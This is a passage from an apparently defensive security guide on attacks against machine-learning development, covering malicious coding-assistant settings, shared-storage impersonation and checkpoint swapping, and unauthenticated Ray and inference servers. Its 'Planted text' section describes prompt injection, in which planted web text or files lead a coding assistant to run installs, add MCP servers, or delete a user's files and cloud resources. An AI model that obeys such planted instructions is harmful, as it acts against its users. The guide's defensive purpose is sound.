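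### Project folders that start programs

A developer can also run an attacker's code by opening a folder. Editors let a project include its own settings so that everyone working on it uses the same tools, and these settings can contain commands. In VS Code, for example, a project can define a task that runs when someone opens the folder.

VS Code has a feature called Workspace Trust, which asks users whether they trust a new folder and runs no tasks until they agree. In 2025 Cursor shipped with it turned off. Even when the feature is on, a researcher who downloads a project normally wants to run it, and refusing trust disables much of what they opened the editor to do.

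Coding assistants have added more settings of this kind. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a malicious project could make Claude Code run commands and leak the user's Anthropic key when the user opened it. They used three features:

- Hooks are commands that the assistant runs automatically at certain moments, for example after editing a file.
- MCP servers are small programs that connect the assistant to other tools, and a project can list the ones it needs.
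- Environment variables can change the address to which the assistant sends its requests, and the user's key travels with each request.

Donenfeld and Vanunu, of the security company Check Point, reported the flaws to Anthropic before publishing them. The features remain useful, so reviewers should read changes to an assistant's settings file as carefully as changes to a program, though many probably don't yet. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) lists the configuration of coding assistants among the blind spots that two attack campaigns exposed in October 2026. Both campaigns used stolen developer credentials.

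### Planted text

Even with clean settings, a coding assistant can pick up an attacker's instructions while it works. A language model receives the user's request, the files it opens and the output of its commands as one long text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from material it was only meant to read. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

Suppose the open model fails to load and a member of the claims team asks the assistant to find out why. The assistant searches the web and finds a discussion where someone has posted a supposed solution, addressed to AI assistants, that tells them to run an installation command. If the assistant treats this as part of its task, it runs the command with the researcher's rights. The attacker does not have to tamper with the researcher's machine, the editor or the model. The same technique worked against the attacker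 of 29 May, whose software followed instructions in an error message.

Two flaws that Cursor fixed in July 2025 let attackers use planted text or files to get around a user's approval. In CVE-2025-54135, outside text, such as a chat message that the user had asked the assistant to summarise, could make the assistant add an entry to its list of MCP servers. Cursor started the new server before the user had accepted the edit. In CVE-2025-54136, Cursor asked for approval of a new MCP server but not of later changes to its command. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for colleagues to approve it, and then replace the command.

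Also in July 2025, an outsider got a change accepted into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for VS Code. The change contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released it in version 1.84.0. The company said that a syntax error had kept the prompt from running and that no customer had lost anything. The case combines a supply-chain attack with planted text, and a scanner that looks for suspicious code could easily miss instructions written in English.

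So far, planted text has done less documented damage than malicious extensions. Security researchers reported the Cursor flaws, and the Amazon attack failed, but GitHub lost thousands of repositories to an ordinary credential stealer in Nx Console. Attackers who can already run code on a developer's machine don't need to manipulate an assistant. But planted text can reach people who install nothing unusual, and assistants now do far more without user approval than they did in 2025.

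### Approval, allow-lists and disposable machines

Most coding assistants can ask before they run a command, which works if the user reads and understands the command every time. The poisoned Nx Console disguised its download as a routine MCP setup task, which a busy developer would probably have approved if asked. People also turn off prompts they find tiresome, as Gao and colleagues found with the setting that lets a downloaded model's code run. Asking before every file listing encourages users to do the same, so it makes sense to ask only before commands that install software, use credentials or contact a new address.

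VS Code lets a company set an allow-list that limits which extensions its staff can install, by publisher, extension or version. A list of approved extensions would have kept out the fake Solidity tool. It would also have kept out the two spying assistants if someone had examined them properly. It might not have kept out all of the 77 imitations, which copied the names and namespaces of real extensions. It would not have stopped the poisoned Nx Console or Claude Code releases unless it named exact versions.

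Naming exact versions means turning off automatic updates, which can deliver a fix, such as Anthropic's of June 2025, before users know they need it. Waiting a day before each update is a reasonable compromise. It would have avoided the Nx Console attack, which was gone within 36 minutes, and the tampered Claude Code extension, which was gone within about 11 hours, but not the GlassWorm versions of January. As with packages, someone has to be able to skip the wait for a security fix. Given Hsu's account, a team should also check that its installer enforces the wait, for example by trying to install something published that morning.

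A disposable development machine limits what any of these attacks can reach. The researcher works in a container or virtual machine that holds one project and short-lived credentials, and deletes it afterwards. A backdoor like the one in the Claude Code extension would be deleted with the machine. An attacker may still escape from the container, as happened in the marimo attack on 29 May. The notebook's container held a token for the cluster and had access to Docker's control socket, and either was enough to escape.

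When VS Code works on a remote machine, it still runs some extensions on the laptop, in particular those that change the editor's appearance. A colour theme like the ones Boychenko found could therefore run on the same laptop as the researcher's personal keys, even if all the code is elsewhere.

For the claims team, the notebook server should be reachable only through a tunnel or a company login, and the laptop should have only a few extensions. The coding assistant should run on a disposable machine that can connect to the package mirror, the team's code repository and little else. If planted text then causes the assistant to run a command, the command can reach only one project's files and a credential that expires that day. The claims letters should not be on that machine, because the assistant can usually fix a program using invented letters instead of real medical histories.

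## Who can read or alter data and checkpoints on shared storage?

Once the claims team trains on a cluster, it can no longer keep the letters on one machine's disk. Every machine in a job reads some of the letters, and every hour or so the job writes a checkpoint that any machine must be able to load after a crash. A distributed file system makes the disks of many servers look like one folder. *Lustre, Hadoop, Accumulo* (2015) describes how Lustre, a file system for supercomputers, does this. One server keeps each file's name, permissions and dates, and others hold pieces of its contents, so a machine can read many pieces at once.

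Teams mostly choose between these kinds of storage:

- NFS (Network File System) shares a folder from a single server. Many small teams start with it.
- HDFS, the file system of the data-processing software Hadoop, spreads very large files over ordinary machines.
- Lustre and Ceph spread files over dedicated storage servers and can feed thousands of machines.
- Object stores, such as Amazon S3, keep whole files under a name, and programs upload or download them through web requests.

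On most high-performance systems, the machines that mount (attach) a file system also enforce its permissions, according to *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. A rogue machine that mounts the file system therefore controls all the data. This design suits a place where one administrator runs every machine, but it suits a research team much less because researchers often have administrator rights on their own computers.

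### Acting as user 1042

Linux gives every user a number. According to *exports(5)*, the Linux manual page for configuring NFS servers, the server uses the user number in each request to decide who may open a file. The client machine supplies that number, and by default the server has no cryptographic proof that it is correct.

Suppose the researcher who runs the training jobs has user ID 1042, and an attacker has taken over a colleague's workstation that also mounts the share. The attacker is root on that workstation, with user ID 0.

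1. The attacker lists the checkpoint folder and sees that the newest file belongs to user 1042.
2. Root can run programs as any user without a password, so the attacker starts one as user 1042.
3. The program overwrites the checkpoint, and the workstation sends the server a write request with the number 1042.
4. The server compares 1042 with the file's owner, finds that they match, and accepts the new contents.
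5. The next training job loads the attacker's file.

NFS's default protection, root squash, doesn't stop this attack, though many administrators expect it to. It replaces user ID 0 with the ID of an anonymous user, normally 65534, so that root on a client isn't root on the server. The attacker's request contains 1042, so the server leaves it unchanged. According to the manual page, root squash doesn't cover other sensitive accounts.

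Another default rejects requests from network ports numbered 1024 or higher. Normally only root can use the lower ports, so this stops an ordinary user from forging requests with their own program. It doesn't stop an attacker who is already root. Restricting the share to known machines doesn't either, because the workstation is one of them.

The attacker may not need to be root. Anyone who can start a container and choose the user number it runs as can act as user 1042 on any share mounted inside it. On a Kubernetes cluster, that may include everyone who can submit a job, unless the administrator has restricted which user numbers jobs can run as.

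### What Kerberos changes

Kerberos is a login system with a central server that checks each user's password and issues encrypted tickets. If the NFS share requires Kerberos, the NFS server identifies the user by the ticket and ignores the user number the client reports. The attacker can still start a program as user 1042, but the NFS server refuses the write without that researcher's ticket.

An administrator can choose between three levels. The basic one, krb5, proves who the user is, which is enough to stop the swap above. The next, krb5i, also detects changes to data crossing the network, and krb5p encrypts the data as well. However, the setting takes a list of permitted methods, and if an administrator leaves the old method on the list to support an older machine, the attacker can still use it.

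Kerberos doesn't protect people who log in to the compromised machine. *The Lustre Storage Architecture* (2019) notes that an attacker could use such a machine to steal users' passwords, making strong authentication useless. An attacker with root access can also copy their tickets. Training jobs make this worse, because a job that runs for a week can't wait for someone to type a password. Such jobs usually rely on a keytab, a file that holds a key for logging in automatically, and root can read that too. Kerberos therefore limits the attacker to impersonating users who have left a ticket or keytab on that machine, rather than any user of the share.

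NFS can also run over TLS, the encryption that websites use. In the stricter mode, the server checks a certificate from each client machine. This keeps unknown machines out, but without Kerberos the server still accepts whatever user number an admitted machine sends.

### HDFS

Impersonating another user is even easier on HDFS in its default mode. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Permissions Guide* explains that the client's operating system determines the user's name. Someone with a laptop on a network that can reach the cluster could create a local account called "hdfs", the usual name of the file system's administrator, and get the administrator's rights. HDFS has no equivalent of root squash to prevent this.

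The developers have documented this openly. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS Administrator Guide* (2008) described the method as suitable for a cooperative community but not for stopping one user from impersonating another. Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop in Secure Mode* still lists "no authentication" as the default and makes operators responsible for keeping attackers off the network.

With Kerberos on, every user and Hadoop service has to prove its identity. The server that tracks where each file's pieces are can then give the client tokens for the pieces it may read, and the storage machines check those tokens. The administrator has to turn on encryption of file contents in transit separately. Alibaba Cloud's *Directory and file access permissions* says that the company's HDFS service supports only the simple mode, not Kerberos, so its users depend on network restrictions to keep impostors out.

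### Lustre's node mapping

Lustre uses ordinary Unix permissions, so the 1042 trick works there too. Its nodemap feature limits the trick's reach by letting the administrator sort client machines into groups and decide how the server translates the user numbers from each group.

In an example from OpenSFS (2026), an organisation that supports Lustre, two tenants share one system, and each uses user IDs from 0 to 100,000. The server stores the first tenant's files under IDs from 100,000 to 200,000, so that tenant's user 1042 becomes 101042 on disk. Root on one of the first tenant's machines can act as any of that tenant's users, but the server won't map any ID it sends to one of the second tenant's. The server also gives each tenant a separate folder. If the claims team shares a cluster with another department, node mapping protects each from the other, but it doesn't protect the team's members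 from one another.

Two settings relax the ID mapping. According to Vef (2025), in *Lustre Nodemap Update*, "trusted" leaves the client's numeric IDs unchanged, "admin" lets root remain root, and the combination is for servers and administrative machines. If an administrator gives both to a researcher's workstation without shifting its IDs, anyone with root on that workstation can read or alter the whole file system.

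The server also has to identify each machine's group, traditionally by its network address. Buisson (2025), in *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*, says the server can rely on addresses if users do not have root on the clients. Otherwise the system needs Kerberos or a shared secret key for each group, so that a machine with a false address fails the key check.

Buisson also presents a newer method, still unfinished in September 2025, in which the key alone decides the group. Administrators don't have to update address lists whenever a machine moves, but they lose a useful second check. According to Lustre Wiki's *Shared Secret Key Authentication And Encryption*, the server traditionally accepts a key only from its group's addresses, whereas under the new method a stolen key would work from any machine that can reach the servers, unless that machine's address is on a ban list.

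### Ceph

Ceph gives each client a secret key, and an administrator can limit the key to certain folders. According to Ceph's documentation, this limit covers only the folder tree. Clients fetch file contents directly from the storage servers, so the administrator has to separate the data there too. Within the permitted folders, the client normally still reports the user number, as with NFS, but an administrator can tie a key to particular users.

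The client software helps enforce permissions, so a bug in it can be enough to let users bypass them. In 2025 Ceph's developers fixed CVE-2025-52555, a flaw in one of Ceph's clients that let an ordinary user change the permissions on a folder owned by root and then read or alter its contents.

### Object stores

Amazon S3 and similar services identify a client by the secret key it uses to sign each request, not by a user number it supplies. The service then checks the policies on that identity and on the bucket, the container that holds the files. The attacker on the workstation would therefore gain nothing by becoming user 1042 and would look for a key instead. Training machines often have one in an environment variable.

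A bucket's policy can also give everyone access without a key. Public buckets are useful for publishing datasets, but a team can easily make a private bucket public by accident. Since April 2023, Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default, but this does not change older buckets, and owners can turn the block off.

Hawkins lists the permissions his team needed to attack models in SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service. Read-only access to SageMaker and S3 was enough to copy a model. Replacing one required write access to S3 but still only read access to SageMaker. The model registry, which records the approved models, kept pointing to the same file even though the file's contents had changed. A team that guards its registry but gives every job write access to the bucket therefore leaves its models open to replacement.

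| Storage | What identifies the user by default | Stronger option | What root on one client can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFS | A user number from the client | Kerberos | Use tickets and keytabs on that machine |
| HDFS | A user name from the client | Kerberos | The same |
| Lustre | A user number from the client | Node mapping with a key for each group | Act as anyone in its own group |
| Ceph | The client's key, then a user number | A key limited to certain folders, data and users | Whatever that key allows |
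| Object store | A signature made with a secret key | Short-lived keys with narrow policies | Use the keys on that machine until they expire |

### What an attacker can do with the files

Read access is enough to steal the weights and the claims letters. Copying changes nothing on the disk, so only a log could reveal it, and storage logs are often sparse. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that adapts NIST's general security rules to supercomputers, gives storage and computing systems lower priority for detailed logging than management and login systems.

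An attacker with write access can alter the training data. They could plant the repair-shop backdoor described earlier by changing the recommendation on a few hundred old letters, without changing the training code.

Swapping a checkpoint is more direct. Jobs usually resume from the newest checkpoint after a crash, so the attacker may only have to wait for the next crash. If the file is a pickle, loading it can also run the attacker's commands. An attacker who can't build a convincing altered model could replace today's checkpoint with the genuine one from last week and set training back a week. Someone might notice a sudden jump in the model's error, but could easily blame it on the crash.

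Attackers can also delete a run. In their 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues say that supercomputing centres often don't back up users' data by default. In their draft overlay, they add that some storage is explicitly temporary, and that intermediate results often change and have little innate value. Such results may matter little when anyone can rerun the simulation in an afternoon, but a training checkpoint is an intermediate result that may be the only product of a week on expensive processors.

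### Where to keep the hash

A team can detect a changed checkpoint by hashing it when the job writes it and again before anything loads it. Many people save the first hash in a text file next to the checkpoint. This works well against accidents, such as a failing disk or an interrupted copy, because they change the checkpoint but not the saved hash.

If a checkpoint's hash is kept in a text file in the same folder, an attacker who can write to that folder can replace the checkpoint and overwrite the old hash with the new file's hash, so the check still passes. File dates aren't reliable evidence of tampering either, because anyone who can act as the file's owner can set them to any value. The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues recommends hashing files and their metadata but doesn't discuss where to store the hashes, which determines whether the method works against an attacker.

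A checkpoint's hash has to be stored where an attacker with access only to the shared storage can't change it, such as a database under a separate account that lets jobs add entries but never edit them. A cryptographic signature also works if the signing key is kept off the shared storage. The loading program should look up the hash for the exact training step it expects, because an attacker could substitute an older checkpoint, which also has a valid hash. It should also load the same bytes it checked, because an attacker could swap the file if the program reopens it after the check.

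None of this helps if the attacker controls the training job itself, which would record the hash of whatever it wrote.

The draft overlay calls regular integrity checks of an entire parallel file system infeasible because there is too much data. Its integrity rule covers only system software, not information that users manage, so checking checkpoints is left to the team. That is a much smaller job, because the team needs to check only the checkpoint it is about to load. At a gigabyte per second, a program can hash a 14-gigabyte checkpoint in 14 seconds.

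### Known attacks and exposures

There is no well-documented public case of an outsider replacing a checkpoint on a company's shared training storage. The closest evidence is from tests like those Hawkins describes, which show that the attack works with ordinary permissions but don't measure how often anyone tries it.

In September 2023 Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link to some open-source training data, and that the link gave access to their entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' workstations with passwords, keys and internal messages. The link also let visitors overwrite and delete files, so anyone who found it could have replaced the models that the researchers were offering to the public, though nobody has shown that this happened.

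In January 2017, attackers wiped data from more than a hundred Hadoop installations whose owners had left HDFS open to the internet. The attackers were vandals or extortionists looking for any unprotected data, and nothing suggests that they were interested in machine learning.

As with tampered libraries, the lack of reports is weak evidence that checkpoints aren't being swapped, because a team that keeps few storage logs and no separate hashes would probably never notice a swap.

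### The cost in speed

People usually object to Kerberos and encryption because they slow storage down, and the measured losses are large. When Microsoft tested the three Kerberos levels for NFS from a single client, average throughput fell by 53% with krb5, 55% with krb5i and 77% with krb5p. The exact numbers call for some caution because, oddly, the average delay rose most with krb5, which does the least work.

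In *SSK configuration* (2018), Mark Roper reported that encryption cut Lustre's reading speed by 81% and writing speed by 53%. He ran one benchmark on five clients in Amazon's cloud, with one virtual machine for file contents and one for metadata. Encryption was done in software. In a reply on the mailing list, Andreas suggested hardware that speeds up encryption, which he expected to help at those speeds but not to keep up with the fastest supercomputer networks.

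These tests measure storage at full speed, which training jobs often don't need. Suppose a job pauses once an hour to write a 14-gigabyte checkpoint, which takes 14 seconds without protection. If protection cuts throughput by 77%, the write takes 61 seconds, and the job loses 47 more seconds an hour, or 1.3% of its time. The same cut would have a larger effect on a job that spends a fifth of its time waiting for data, as one that trains on video might. That job would take 67% longer, or about 23% longer with krb5 alone, which is enough to stop the swap by user 1042.

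The draft overlay says that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not be practical yet and suggests private networks that outsiders can't reach. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, and it adapts 60 controls, as the draft did. A private network keeps eavesdroppers out, but the attacker in the NFS example is already on a machine inside it. Administrators who skip encryption for speed should therefore decide about authentication separately.

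Speed is a weak reason for the claims team to avoid Kerberos, because text is small and the letters may fit in the training machines' memory after one reading. The bigger problem is that running a Kerberos server and looking after keytabs is a lot of work for ten people. An object store is probably easier. Each training job can have its own short-lived key that lets it read the letters but not change them, and write checkpoints only to its own folder. The team should also set the store to keep old versions of each file and deny the jobs permission to delete them, so that it can recover a swapped or deleted checkpoint. If the team stays with NFS, it should mount the share only on machines where no researcher has root access or can choose a container's user ID, and make the letters read-only for everyone except the person who prepares them.

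## What happens when training and serving software can be reached without a password?

The programs that run the claims team's training jobs and answer its requests often trust any machine that can reach them, much as NFS trusts the user number that a client sends. The team might use several of these programs:

- Ray spreads a Python program over many machines. One of them, the head node, accepts jobs and hands out the work.
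- Kubeflow is a set of tools for running notebooks and training jobs on Kubernetes through a web dashboard.
- MLflow keeps training records and finished models.
- vLLM, NVIDIA Triton and Ollama are inference servers. vLLM serves language models to many users at once, Triton serves models of many kinds, and people often use Ollama to run an open model on their own computer.

Ray and Kubeflow are designed to run whatever code a user submits. Inference servers do a narrower job, but many also accept commands to load or delete models. Ollama accepts these commands without a password. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach it, but people who want to use it from another device often make it listen on every network address. Anyone who finds it can then use the processor or delete the models.

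Kubeflow's developers also kept its dashboard off the internet by default. In June 2020 Microsoft reported that some users had changed this for convenience, and that attackers had used the exposed dashboards to start containers that mined cryptocurrency. The attackers didn't need a flaw in the software, because the dashboard is meant for starting containers.

### The dispute over Ray

In November 2023, security researchers published five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company that develops it, had fixed four by the end of the month. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was that Ray had no login, so anyone who could send a request to its dashboard could run jobs on the cluster.

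Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's lack of a login is neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It reasons that Ray is designed to run code for people on other machines, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already allowed to run any code. Operators therefore have to secure Ray from outside the cluster by keeping untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared that users would rely on it and neglect to isolate their clusters. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login as an extra layer of protection.

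Bishop Fox, a security company that had reported three of the problems, gave users similar advice. It told them to keep Ray on an isolated network and, if outsiders needed the dashboard, to put it behind a proxy that requires a login. The two companies disagreed, however, on whether Ray should be secure without these precautions.

Vulnerability databases kept the entry. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) flags it as disputed and includes Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant. Entries normally list a version that fixes the problem, but no version of Ray fixed this one, so updating did not protect users.

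### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been submitting jobs to open Ray clusters since late 2023. It named the campaign ShadowRay and called it the first known attack on AI workloads, although the attacks on Kubeflow came earlier. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) quotes press reports that the clusters leaked database logins, tokens for the payment service Stripe that attackers could have used to drain accounts, and tokens for reading companies' Slack messages.

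A different group began a larger campaign, possibly as early as September 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reconstructed it from the job histories and logs of compromised clusters:

1. The attackers sent a small job to many addresses. It told the server to contact a website they were watching, so every vulnerable cluster identified itself.
2. A second job counted the cluster's processors and claimed about 60% of them for mining cryptocurrency, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue.
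3. Ray's own scheduler then started the malware on every machine in the cluster.
4. The malware took the names of ordinary system processes and fetched updates every 15 minutes.
5. Captured clusters searched the internet for more open ones.

One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another, the miner occupied nearly 24 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle. Rival gangs on the same machines killed each other's miners and blocked each other's connections.

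The attackers also stole the login to a production database. A shared NFS folder attached to one server held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could have copied models from such machines, but they don't show that this happened.

Takedowns did little to stop the attackers. GitLab removed their malware repository on 5 November 2025, and five days later they had a new one on GitHub. When GitHub closed the account hosting it on 17 November, they opened another within two hours.

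### Ray gets a login

Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) announced a login three days after Oligo published its report. The operator creates a token that every machine and user must send with each request. Ray 2.52.0 included the feature that month but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a separate vulnerability with a severity of 9.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) notes that this identifier, the second in the dispute, conflicts with the first.

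The ShadowRay attackers depended on clusters that their owners had opened to the internet, so Anyscale could fairly blame operators for ignoring its instructions. Operators are harder to blame for CVE-2025-62593, because it let attackers reach Ray on a developer's laptop that nobody had exposed.

Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking whether the browser's description of itself began with "Mozilla". Firefox and Safari, but not Chrome, let a page change that description. The attacker also had to get past the browser's rule that a page may read data only from its own site, which they could do with DNS rebinding. The attacker's site name first points to their own server and then to the visitor's laptop, so the browser treats both as one site. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) confirms that opening a malicious page or seeing a malicious advertisement was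 enough to let the attacker run commands on the laptop. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), an attacker could use the same route to reach other Ray servers on the laptop's network.

Version 2.52.0 replaced the check with a proper one, but it did not cover deletion requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) explains that, in versions up to 2.53.0, a web page that could reach the dashboard could still delete jobs or shut down a model service. A token stops both attacks because a page from another site cannot read or guess it.

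On 17 August 2026, almost nine months after the fix was released, CISA listed the first flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to install the patch. Saglam now describes isolation and login as complementary, which is close to what Anyscale's critics had wanted since 2023.

Ray's login default is changing in two stages. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turns the login on when a Python script starts Ray on one machine. Someone who starts a head node by hand without having created a token still gets an open cluster and a warning, according to Ray's documentation. The Ray developers write in the notes for version 2.61 that, from that release, the head node will refuse to start in this case unless the operator deliberately disables the login. The newest version on PyPI was still 2.60.1 in late 2026. Most existing clusters probably have the old default,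 since the two most downloaded versions that autumn, 2.56.1 and 2.55.1, predate the change.

Anyscale's worry about false security was reasonable, because all users of a cluster share one token, which never expires and gives its holder full control. The token is stored in a plain text file by default and sent over the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. Even this weak login would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers at their first request. Anyscale left it out for two years, which exposed operators who had not read the instructions.

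### One mistake in six inference servers

A large language model may need to run on several machines that send each other messages. Many inference servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into a Python object. Loading a malicious pickle can run commands, so anyone who can send a message to this function can run commands on the receiving machine.

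Oligo Security found this function in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then found the same pattern in other projects. It published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Kept pickle but checks that each message comes from a machine with a shared secret |
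| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format that holds only data |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. Modular's developers borrowed code from both projects. Oligo gives no comparable evidence that vLLM's developers copied Meta's code, and since the dangerous function is part of a popular library, they may have made the mistake independently. Fixing the original code does not fix the copies, and a scanner that looks for known vulnerable versions of vLLM won't find vLLM's code inside SGLang.

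The responses also differ in strength. Switching to JSON or msgpack removes the danger, because a message can no longer contain instructions that the receiver will run. NVIDIA's check blocks senders who don't have the secret, but an attacker on any machine that holds it can still send a malicious pickle to the others.

The flaw's severity depends on who can send the messages. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. According to the vLLM developers' notice, secondary machines accept pickles from the main one, so an attacker would normally have to take over the main machine first. The developers left the old engine unrepaired because it was no longer the default. That decision is defensible for a team with one server, but on a large cluster an attacker who controls the main machine can use the flaw to take over many others.

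### What attackers gain from other flaws

In August 2026 attackers began using CVE-2026-64849, a critical flaw in MLflow, to steal credentials (Arghire, 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*). The flaw allows server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes the server send web requests to addresses the outsider chooses. The requests come from inside the company's network, so they can reach services that the outsider cannot reach directly. Ahmed (2026), in *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow, an AI Platform Downloaded 30M Times*, notes that the attacker needs no login and can also reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address from which a machine collects its own cloud credentials. The flaw does not let the attacker run code on the MLflow server, but an attacker who has those credentials may not need to.

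Triton's three most serious flaws of 2025 could have let an attacker steal models or alter their answers. Wiz found that an oversized request produced an error message containing the name of a private area of memory. Triton also lets users register areas of memory for faster transfers, and it did not check whether an area belonged to the user. An attacker could register the private area, read and change its contents, and eventually run commands on the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in August 2025.

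A vLLM flaw disclosed in February 2026, CVE-2026-22778, worked similarly. A faulty image produced an error message that revealed where the program kept its data in memory, and a crafted video then exploited a bug in the video decoder to run commands. Only servers that accepted images and video were vulnerable. Requiring a login would have kept outsiders from attacking such a server, but any customer allowed to send it questions could still have taken it over.

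Attackers could bypass the login on LiteLLM's gateway, which the claims team could place in front of vLLM. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the part of LiteLLM that connects models to other tools accepted any made-up token as valid. Logged-in users could exploit a second flaw, which was in LiteLLM's guardrails. These are safety checks on prompts and replies that an administrator can write in Python, which makes LiteLLM another service that runs submitted code. The code ran as root, and in Wiz's tests it gave access to the machine's cloud credentials.

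### Counting exposed servers

Estimates of how many Ray clusters are open to the internet differ widely. In March 2024, Oligo put the number in the thousands, while Censys found 315 exposed dashboards. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz gave figures of over 200,000 and over 230,000 in the same article. They describe the growth as tenfold in one place, but elsewhere give a starting point of a few thousand, which would imply a much larger increase.

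These numbers come from companies that try to connect to every address on the internet and compare the replies with a known pattern. Lumelsky and Elbaz took theirs from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A matching reply shows that something looks like Ray, but not that the machine would run a stranger's job or that it holds anything valuable.

Some of those machines are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge this but don't estimate how many. The share can be very large. A Shodan search reported by SiliconANGLE (2024) found more than 240,000 apparent servers for Confluence, a document-sharing program, but only a small fraction were genuine. Researchers set up more honeypots after news of an attack, so a sharp rise in apparent servers after a well-known incident may be partly due to new decoys.

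Real servers can also be harmless. Of the 315 hosts that Censys found, 77% showed a login page. Ray had no login at the time, so the page probably came from a protective proxy or another program on the same machine. Oligo's count of thousands of exposed ZeroMQ connections may likewise include harmless ones, because many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle and the initial reply looks the same either way.

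Counts over a long period can also overstate the number of hosts. In January 2026 SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, seen over 293 days. Many people run Ollama at home, where internet providers change IP addresses from time to time, so the same computer could have been counted more than once.

Wiz's September 2026 scan of LiteLLM is more informative because it tested the login. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 294 of 3,074 gateways accepted "sk-1234" as the administrator's key. Shriki describes these 294 as gateways that accepted a default key or required no login, and a gateway without a login would presumably accept any key. Some could also be decoys, since a good decoy accepts an easy password. About 90% of the 3,074 gateways rejected the key, which a count of exposed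 addresses would not have shown.

A team can check its own servers more reliably than these surveys can. In 2024 Anyscale released a script that tests whether Ray's ports are open from outside the network. An open port may still require a login, though, and the script can miss an exposed server if a firewall forwards a different port to Ray. Trying to submit a harmless job from outside without a token is a better test.

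### Why one private network is not enough

Keeping these services off the internet would have prevented both ShadowRay campaigns and most of the other attacks described here. It takes little effort and also protects against undiscovered flaws, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has already gained access to a machine inside the network.

Suppose the claims team has put Ray, MLflow and vLLM on the company network without logins, and a researcher installs a poisoned editor extension. The attacker can send requests from that researcher's laptop, and Ray will run the attacker's job on every machine in the cluster. The attacker can then read the claims letters, because training jobs have access to them, and can download or replace the finished models through MLflow. This requires no other vulnerability because, as Saglam points out, every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorised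 to submit work.

The risk grows with the number of machines on the network. If attackers have an independent 1% chance per year of getting into each of 40 machines, including laptops, the chance that they get into at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. When no service requires a login, that is roughly the chance of losing everything. Dividing the machines into four separate networks of ten leaves the chance that some network has an intruder at 33%, but lowers the chance for each network to about 10%. The real figures are unknown, and laptops are probably much riskier than servers, which is a good reason to keep them on a different network from the cluster.

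A login on each service helps in the same situation only if the attacker can't find the token on the laptop, and a researcher who submits jobs every day will normally have Ray's token there. The team can avoid this by submitting jobs through a gateway that checks each person's own account. Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe such an option for Ray on Kubernetes, where the cluster's existing permissions determine who may log in. The same releases can restrict which containers may connect to Ray and require both ends of a connection to prove their identity with certificates. Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform enforces isolation and login for Ray clusters by default.

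None of these measures separates the jobs within one Ray cluster, since any job can start work on every machine in it. The team should therefore use separate clusters for work it trusts to different degrees, training on the claims letters in one and trying out unfamiliar models in another that has its own token and cannot read the letters. This wastes some computing power when one cluster is idle and the other is full. Creating a cluster for each job and deleting it afterwards reduces the waste and removes any malware the job left behind.

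Patching quickly matters most for software that outsiders have to reach, such as the gateway in front of the claims model. Saglam advises looking for old versions of Ray in lockfiles, container images and long-lived notebook environments, because upgrading the main cluster does not change those. The team also has to check its settings after upgrading, because a head node started by hand on Ray 2.60.1 can have every published fix and still run any job it receives without requiring a token.

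## How does one stolen identity on a cloud platform become control of many systems?

A login on Ray or MLflow controls who may use that one program. On a cloud platform, the program also has its own identity, and anyone who takes over the program can use that identity. Suppose the claims team moves its training to a managed machine learning service such as Amazon SageMaker, Google Vertex AI or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, where the provider runs the notebooks, training machines and model servers. The team no longer has to patch most of these, but it still has to decide what each one is allowed to do.

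### How programs get their rights

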